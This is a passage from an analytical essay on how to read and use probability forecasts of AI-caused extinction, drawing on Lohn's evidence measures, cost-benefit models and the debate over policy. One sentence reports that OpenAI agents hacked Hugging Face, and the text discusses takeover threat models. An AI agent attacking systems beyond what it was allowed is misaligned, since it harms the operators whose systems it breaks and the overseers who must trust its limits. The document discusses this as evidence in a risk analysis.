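There is some evidence that the warnings don't put investors off. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked financial analysts about them two days after Coxon's post. An analyst at S&P said the end of civilisation didn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention was what a company wants before first selling shares to the public. If anything, the danger counted in the companies' favour, because governments and businesses would have to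 buy AI to defend themselves against it. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the White House might respond by taking a stake in Anthropic. A few interviews can't establish the overall effect, and a warning can help a share sale even if the person who gave it didn't intend that.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues the opposite, that as marketing the September warnings would be "a massive failure". Politicians responded to them by calling for hearings and pauses, which could slow the companies down just when they need to grow. The newsletter also points out that the whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but it doesn't treat this as invalidating what they say.

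The two Anthropic researchers' statements are also unlike a company sales pitch. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company might like its product to sound powerful, but it would be unlikely to announce that it doesn't know how to make its future products safe.

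Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, which is good evidence against a financial motive for promoting the company, but the account is his own and he didn't say how much the shares would have been worth. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. His OpenAI shares, however, could rise if the warnings made AI companies in general look more valuable, or fall if the warnings led to a pause.

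### What the prospectus proves

Anthropic has since repeated the warning to investors. In its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it wrote that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page document.

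Companies list risks because the law requires it, and shareholders may later sue a company that leaves out a known danger. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. But the law doesn't fully explain Anthropic's filing. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, spent only about 38 of its filing's 277 pages on risks. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction.

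The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk, whereas officers and directors have to sign a prospectus. This is a fair point, but the signatures mainly discourage a company from leaving risks out. Listing a remote danger does a company little harm, and the word "could" is consistent with a chance of 0.01 percent. The passage therefore suggests that Anthropic and its lawyers thought the risk was too serious to omit, but it gives almost no support to Hubinger's 10 percent. It also doesn't disprove the charge that such warnings are marketing, since Anthropic told the same investors that buying its shares would help to reduce the dangers.

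### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

A speaker's motive matters most when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose a disinterested expert would issue a warning in 80 percent of cases where a danger is serious and 10 percent of cases where it isn't. A warning is then eight times as likely if the danger is serious, so a listener who initially put the chance of serious danger at 10 percent should raise it to about 47 percent. If the expert gains from warnings and would issue one in 90 percent of serious cases and 60 percent of the others, the listener should raise it only to about 14 percent. A reassurance from someone who profits from AI should be discounted in the same way.

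Inexperience can similarly lower the weight of testimony. Gold points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. This matters if people believe the 10 percent figure only because an expert gave it.

A listener can check the steps of an argument without trusting the person who made it. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, and face the same objections, no matter who chose them. Similarly, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that is evidence about how AI agents can behave, whatever anyone stands to gain from mentioning it.

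In practice, forecasters often mix arguments that readers can check with claims that readers must take on trust. People with a motive may report only the facts that suit them, so readers should look for what is missing. If a step in an argument depends on a company's confidential results, readers have to take the speaker's word for it. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei partly answered the charge of hype by saying that some of his company's claims "can be verified now" while others depend on the future. His 25 percent forecast is not among the claims people can already verify, so accepting it still requires trust in him.

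### Three forecasts compared

Here is how the tests apply to Hubinger's figure, the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, and an unexplained claim that the risk is practically zero.

| Test | Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" | The superforecasters' 0.38 percent | "Practically zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Clear event and deadline, but no upper limit | Clear event and deadline | Often no deadline |
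| Reasons | Names a route, self-improving AI, but not how it leads to 10 percent | Published, though much of the reasoning is speculative | None given |
| What would change it | Not stated | Some superforecasters later named warning signs | Not stated |
| Revisions | No earlier figure given | 0.225 percent in a later survey, with no single reason | None given |
| Coherence | Too few numbers to test | Consistent across dates and sizes of disaster | Implies that superintelligence almost certainly won't come or won't kill everyone |
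| Interests and pressures | Studies the danger and works for a company that sells AI | Prizes for predicting other people's answers | Depends on the speaker, and strong for anyone selling AI |

The superforecasters' median does best, largely because the tournament's organisers supplied the definitions and asked for written reasons. But nobody can question a median, and the reasons behind it come from many people who disagree with one another. Some of them may have reached similar numbers for incompatible reasons.

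Hubinger could improve his forecast considerably by also posting his chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 and his chance of extinction if it does. Readers could then test whether the two figures fit his total and see which one they disputed. Someone who says "practically zero" could do the same. The two forecasters might disagree mainly about when superintelligence will arrive, which they could check within ten years, or about whether people could control it, which would be much harder to settle.

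## Using disputed forecasts in decisions: single numbers, ranges and measures of evidence

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can tell whether Hubinger or the superforecasters are closer to the truth, and doing nothing counts as a decision. Officials could pick one of the numbers, work with a range, or ask forecasters for something other than a probability.

### What one number leaves out

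Even a correct forecast can be useless. Harford retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even if the forecast was accurate, the company needed to know that customers would soon want laptops and game consoles. A minister who somehow learned that the chance of extinction was exactly 10 percent would be in a similar position, because she would not know from the figure whether audits, a treaty or a ban would reduce that chance.

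A risk researcher who commented on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests starting with the decisions, since p(doom) matters only for its effect on them. Officials would first work out how high the risk would have to be to change each decision. They would then need to judge only whether the risk is above or below that threshold, which is often easier than estimating its exact size.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it, which matters to anyone who can investigate before acting. Suppose a precaution removes a risk entirely but costs as much as a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If officials know that the risk is 5 percent, they should take the precaution, and more research would be pointless. If they instead think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 percent, the average is still 5 percent, and they should still take the precaution if they have to choose today.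 But if research could reveal which figure was right, they could skip the precaution half the time. Their average loss would fall from the equivalent of a 2 percent chance of catastrophe to about 1.05 percent (half of 0.1 plus half of 2), so the research is worth almost half as much as the precaution costs.

### A die with three unseen faces

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report their evidence separately from their probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he distinguishes chance, such as not knowing which face of an ordinary die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn thinks far more of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance than from chance, and that probability represents ignorance badly.

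His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how certain you are that the next roll will be a star, you can answer 1/6, or about 17 percent, because you know of one star among six faces. If they ask how likely a star is, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. If they ask whether a star could come up, the answer is 4/6, or about 67 percent, because you can rule out only the two blank faces.

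Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Unlike probabilities, Belief in a star and Belief in a blank don't have to add up to 1. Here they are 1/6 and 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. As you see more faces, Belief and Plausibility move closer together, and once you have seen all six, both equal the probability.

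For AI, Lohn suggests that each expert give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). He calculates a probability from them by ignoring *I*:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

He applies this to the 25 percent that the worried participants gave at the start of the 2023 adversarial collaboration. An expert who reports [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims no ignorance and thinks the evidence is three to one against catastrophe. An expert who reports [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also gives catastrophe a probability of 25 percent, but claims to know almost nothing. For the second expert, the Belief in catastrophe is 0.1 percent and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7 percent.

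New evidence would move the two experts' probabilities by very different amounts. If the one who knows almost nothing found another 0.001 of evidence for catastrophe, their probability would rise to 0.002/0.005, or 40 percent. If the other expert shifted the same amount from *N* to *C*, theirs would rise to 25.1 percent. A policymaker who heard "25 percent" from both could not tell that one of the figures might be very different in a month.

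But the two triplets match only because Lohn's formula assumes that what the expert doesn't know would turn out like what they do know. Someone could just as reasonably divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The expert with 0.996 of ignorance would then give catastrophe a probability of 49.9 percent, and the chance of a star on the die would be 5/12 instead of 1/3. Lohn's method doesn't remove the old difficulty of turning ignorance into a probability, but it does let readers see how much of a probability depends on such an assumption.

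Lohn also shows that two people whose probabilities differ 250-fold could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1 percent, and a worried person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has one of 25 percent. Both have a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005, and they differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this describes the real participants, because the worried ones cited evidence for catastrophe, such as the fate of less intelligent species, though nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

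Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Asking takes almost no effort, and the answers would be informative even without any mathematics. He expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" for AI might lead to stronger policies. However, Plausibility is highest when there is no evidence against a claim, so a danger that nobody has studied gets a Plausibility of 1. Officials who acted on Plausibility alone would have to act on every such danger.

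### Combining two experts

Lohn then asks how to combine the views of two invented experts, one 15 percent certain of catastrophe and the other 20 percent. The answer depends mainly on what they mean by the remaining 85 and 80 percent. If all of it is ignorance, the chance that neither has good evidence for catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, so the combined Belief is 32 percent, higher than either expert's own. The Plausibility is 100 percent because neither has any evidence against catastrophe.

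If the remainder is all evidence against catastrophe, the experts both point to catastrophe in 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percent, of the combinations, both point away from it in 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, and contradict each other in the other 29 percent. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, which gives 3/71, or 4.2 percent, for catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance, so Belief stays at 3 percent and Plausibility is 32 percent.

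Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30 percent and counts the other 70 percent as ignorance. For this case he adds a third method, logarithmic pooling, which suits experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently.

| What the experts' remainder means | Method | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
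| All evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Under this rule, forecasts of 15 and 20 percent combine to 4.2 percent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result if both experts started at 50 percent and each then found separate evidence that lowered the figure. But if they started at 1 percent, each must have found evidence that raised it a great deal, and the same two forecasts combine to about 81 percent. The rule therefore assumes a starting figure, which is exactly what sceptics and worried forecasters disagree about.

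Lohn admits that having several combination rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 percent sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1 percent. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Lohn also accepts that experts asked for Belief are still trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be worse at it than at giving probabilities because they have had less practice. His main goal is clearer communication, and the two extra questions serve that goal better than the combination rules do.

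### What a tenth less risk is worth

Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 800,000 lives if the risk is 0.1 percent (8 billion × 0.001 × 0.1) and 80 million if the risk is 10 percent. These benefits differ a hundredfold, but a measure that costs little is worth taking at either risk estimate.

Economists judge how much to spend on reducing a risk of death by putting a dollar value on the reduction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. Cutting a 10 percent risk by a tenth is therefore worth $100,000 per person, while cutting a 0.1 percent risk by a tenth is worth $1,000.

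| Cost of the measure per American | Lowest risk at which it is worth taking |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.01% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $20,000 | 2% |
| $100,000 | 10% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent should be willing to pay up to $3,800, so that person and Hubinger have no reason to disagree about a $1,000 measure. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (2026) similarly thought that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same policies. On these assumptions, both figures would justify any measure costing less than $20,000 per person, and they would lead to different choices only for measures costing between $20,000 and $170,000.

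How well the measure works matters as much as the size of the risk. If it cuts the risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth, every threshold in the table is 100 times higher, and even the $1,000 measure needs a risk of 10 percent. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of dangerous superintelligence within a decade justifies precautions. A commenter objected that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. That is too sweeping, since researchers can already test how AI systems respond to correction, but the objection is relevant because a measure that does not work is worthless whatever one's p(doom).

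Economists who have modelled the problem mostly recommend large sums. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a COVID mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk was justified, even when he placed no value on future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should pay at least 10 percent of consumption each year, even at the low risk estimates it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But that calculation assumes the payment makes a good outcome certain, which no known safety programme can do. Jones's figure is a better guide because it accounts for how effective the spending would be.

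A long halt to AI development is different because it is expensive and could lead to deaths. Suppose it would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million people. It would save lives overall only if the risk is above 6.25 percent, because a tenth of 6.25 percent of 8 billion is 50 million. The halt would meet that condition under Hubinger's figure but not under the superforecasters', so this decision depends on which forecast is used.

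*The Economics of p(doom)* finds a much lower threshold for deciding whether to build transformative AI at all. If the danger comes all at once, when AI takes over, a ruler who cared about everyone's welfare should accept the technology only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If the danger keeps growing as people get richer, the ruler should never accept it. The tournament superforecasters first put the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent, above the limit, and later at 0.225 percent, below it. So on this model, even forecasters known for their scepticism can't confidently recommend going ahead. The threshold also depends heavily on how much people value becoming very rich compared with staying alive, and AI forecasters can't settle that question.

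The timing of a pause in AI development can matter as much as the size of the risk, so two people who agree on the overall risk could still disagree about a pause because they disagree about the date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a pause gives safety researchers time to learn but leaves people exposed to whatever dangerous model already exists. An extra month at the start lowers the cumulative hazard (the yearly risk added up over time) by 0.117, which makes survival about 12 percent more likely than without it. The benefit shrinks as the period goes on, and from almost 16 months in, a pause does more harm than good. If companies move their research computing into safety work during the pause, the benefit of a month at the start more than doubles, but it still runs out before month 17. These figures come from one invented scenario,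 and later pauses could be more useful if stronger models greatly speed up safety research.

### Ranges instead of a single figure

Many philosophers think that someone with poor evidence shouldn't have one precise credence. They represent the person's opinion by a set of probabilities, such as all those from 0.1 to 10 percent. For the half-seen die, the set runs from 1/6 to 4/6, the same limits as Belief and Plausibility. Lohn warns that the limits can differ when an analyst combines the opinions of experts who disagree.

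A set is a more honest description of the evidence on AI than a single number, and some decisions are easy to make with one. If a measure is worth taking at every probability in the set, a person should take it. But the 50-million-life halt is worth taking at 10 percent and not at 0.1 percent, so the person needs a further rule. These are the expected deaths:

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
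|---|---|---|
| No halt | 8 million | 800 million |
| Halt | 57.2 million | 770 million |

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of how climate economists deal with the same problem, describes two rules. The max-min rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here is the halt, with 770 million expected deaths instead of 800 million. The min-max regret rule is to work out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice, and to choose the option for which that figure is smallest. Halting could lead to 49.2 million more expected deaths than not halting, and not halting could lead to 30 million more than halting, so the choice under this rule is not to halt. The review concludes that max-min is often too conservative and that no method gives policymakers a unique answer.

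So a person who refuses to choose a probability still has to choose a rule, which determines how much to sacrifice in one possible world for safety in another. They also have to choose the limits of the set. If its upper limit drops from 10 to 5 percent, max-min rejects the halt too, because the worst cases become 400 million without it and 410 million with it. People who disagreed about the right number can then disagree about whose number belongs in the set. Including every number between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because under Bayes' theorem the set will still contain all of them after any evidence short of proof.

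Someone who thinks 0.1 and 10 percent are equally likely can avoid these rules by using the average, 5.05 percent. The average is the right input here because the expected number of lives saved rises in proportion to the risk, though Bates was right to warn that averages can mislead. At 5.05 percent, the halt would save an expected 40.4 million lives and lose 50 million, so this person would reject it.

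Decisions based on ranges can still favor strong action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) looked for climate policies that perform well across several economic models, without assigning a probability to each model, and found that these policies require faster emissions cuts. Whether ranges would also favor strong action on AI depends on whether the worst cases come from building it or from delaying it.

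### What a government may do with a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different kind of objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, one that applies to governments but not to researchers who publish such forecasts or companies that use them. They argue that a government has to justify its use of power to the people it governs, and that in a liberal democracy it should not limit their freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must be able to give the public the forecaster's reasons for it, which is impossible if the forecaster has only a hunch.

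They think this matters most when a policy is costly and some people bear much more of the cost than others. Their example is a ban on publishing the inner workings of AI models. Small companies and researchers who depend on open models would lose a lot and could reasonably ask why they should make this sacrifice for a danger nobody can demonstrate.

The calculations above show why Narayanan and Kapoor insist on this. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk seems to justify enormous spending or a complete halt to AI development. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that it outweighs every other concern, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Jones's case for spending more doesn't require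 counting future people, but it still depends on the probability of catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject as an input.

They propose that governments instead choose policies compatible with a range of estimates that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives similar advice and recommends evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. People with very different expectations can agree on much of this. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, call for transparency from developers, independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. The computing professor Hussein Abbass told AFP that the percentages are "absolutely unscientific" but that governments should still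 regulate AI (Prothom Alo, *Doomsday tech*, 2026).

But requiring a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible rules out anything whose only benefit is protection against catastrophe. A $1,000 measure with no other use would fail, even though it would be worth $100,000 per person at a 10 percent risk. Few people apply this standard to their house insurance. A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Transparency and audits would probably help in that case, but they might not be nearly enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time if AI reaches human level as early as some company leaders expect.

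If a government needs a justification that reasonable people can accept before it restricts AI developers, it may also need one before it lets them continue. Narayanan and Kapoor don't pursue this implication of the principle about freedom. People who fear AI could reasonably refuse to let companies expose them to a danger that the companies' own researchers put above 10 percent. Véliz doubts the forecasts, but she told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk "are not the ones making the decisions".

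### The case for using the numbers

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within a month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that they make forecasts too, but in words. They call the risk "negligible" for the purpose of choosing policies, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. She asks by how much, and what range of risk estimates their preferred policies are meant to suit. Like Alexander, she finds words such as "unlikely" too vague, and she adds that such words make forecasters hard to hold to account.

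To show how numbers can help, she imagines a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. A sceptic who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance would be much more surprised by it than a worried person who had given it 80 percent. The sceptic would raise their estimate of the existential risk from AI from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the worried person would raise theirs from 10 to 10.2 percent.

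The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's stated total. This mistake is a good argument for her position, because a reader can find it in a minute. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would make them "more concerned", nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

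Hickman's best evidence comes from the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Metaculus forecast of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Following the forecast would have given a clearer warning than trying to weigh up the articles. But that question was settled within weeks, and forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border. A rising p(doom) could equally reflect a change of mood among the people who report it.

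Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers communicate much. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather people said bluntly that they were worried. Their October 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* addresses policymakers in particular, who are used to forecasts from tested models and may assume that these come from such models too. Hickman partly agrees. She says the exact spread of p(doom) figures matters less to policymakers than identifying the warning signs of catastrophe and deciding how much risk is unacceptable.

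In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends acting on weak evidence when the stakes are high. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100.

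For AI, Price suggests a much stricter comparison, with the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, which is about one in 10 million. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is 38,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, because airlines run their risk about 100,000 times a day and humanity would run this one once. But even a limit 1,000 times higher would be 0.01 percent, still far below the superforecasters' figure.

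Price accepts that experts' probabilities for AI are rough and disputed. He replies that risk managers always have to work with rough numbers when they can't avoid a choice, as with *Challenger*, where there were no large trials to learn from. He also considers the worry that his principle would forbid almost anything, since a person can always invent a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those probabilities have no basis. But his argument does shift the burden of proof to anyone who calls the danger negligible, who would need good reason to be confident of that.

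Both sides therefore say that the burden of proof is unequal, but they put it on different people. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors test many healthy people because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price treats AI risk like a possible heart attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI like a conviction. The two standards can apply to different policies. A hunch from informed people is enough to justify funding research and inspecting AI systems, much as chest pain justifies a test. A government should need much stronger evidence to close down an industry.

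### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about AI can change the outcome. If a warning leads governments and companies to take precautions that work, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning looks foolish. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as threats that people expected to destroy civilisation and that have not done so. This is a reason for caution about new predictions of doom. But in some of these cases people signed treaties, passed laws and changed technologies because of the warnings, so we can't tell from the list how many of the warnings were wrong when people made them.

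Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without strict controls and a 2 percent chance with them, while a sceptic says 0.1 percent either way. If governments impose no controls and no catastrophe occurs, the outcome favours the sceptic's forecast by 0.999 to 0.85, or about 1.18 to 1. If they impose controls and no catastrophe occurs, it favours the sceptic's forecast by only about 1.02 to 1. A good outcome therefore provides less evidence about whether a warning was correct if the warning led governments to reduce the risk.

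Publishing a forecast can change the risk so that no single number is right, however much the forecaster knows. For example, the risk might be 15 percent without the controls and 2 percent with them, and governments might impose them only if the published forecast is above 5 percent. Any forecast above 5 percent would then be too high, because the controls would reduce the risk to 2 percent, and any forecast of 5 percent or less would be too low, because the risk would stay at 15 percent.

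Low forecasts can mislead for a related reason. Another reader of Hanania's post pointed out that some optimists may give low figures because they expect governments to ban or tightly regulate dangerous AI. If so, those figures depend on regulation and can't sensibly be used to argue that it is unnecessary.

Warnings may also increase the danger. *We're all going to die?* (2026), an essay by a political scientist, describes Nathan Sears's argument that governments can worsen existential threats by treating them as matters of national security. A government warned that superintelligent AI could overpower everyone may decide to build it before a rival does.

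Véliz told The Irish Times that people who pay a lot of attention to doom forecasts and panic over them increase the risk, because frightened people can become paralysed or hand undeserved power to those who promise safety. She warned in particular about technology companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk". Her 2026 book *Prophecy* argues more broadly that predictions are often instruments of power. In an interview for *Prophecy and Prediction*, she described predictions as acts that can fulfil or defeat themselves. Dave Troy Presents' *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz* reports her view that warnings about killer robots distract from AI's usefulness to authoritarian governments.

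Anthropic's prospectus offers shares as a way to reduce the danger, which fits her warning about companies quite closely. Her claim that the forecasts increase the overall risk is harder to support. She describes how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does, and the September warnings also led politicians to call for hearings and pauses. Reassuring forecasts could also make a catastrophe more likely, if people relax because an expert told them the risk was practically zero.

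A conditional forecast solves several of these problems. A forecaster who publishes "15 percent without strict controls and 2 percent with them" can be right whatever governments do. If governments adopt the controls and no catastrophe follows, people can see that the forecaster expected this. They can also see that the 2 percent depends on the controls, so it is no reason to do without them. Officials also get the number they need most, the 13-point difference the controls would make.

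The forecaster has to word the condition carefully, because governments are more likely to impose controls if they have already seen signs of danger. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Controls would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent if it is dangerous and from 1 to 0.5 percent if it is safe. Governments impose them in 90 percent of the dangerous cases and 10 percent of the safe ones. The risk is then about 9 percent where there are controls and 2.9 percent where there are none, so controls look harmful even though they halve the risk in both kinds of case. Officials should instead ask what the risk would be if governments imposed controls whatever they had seen, and what it would be if they never did. It would be 5.25 percent with controls and 10.5 percent without.

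Conditional forecasts also partly answer Véliz's objection. She writes that "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced", and a forecaster who gives separate figures for different policies is describing a future that people can still choose. But the higher figure may frighten people just as much, and a company can still present itself as the safeguard that would bring the lower one. Officials can ask for the same forecast under safeguards the company doesn't control, such as outside audits or an international limit on computing power, and put the question to forecasters who don't work there.
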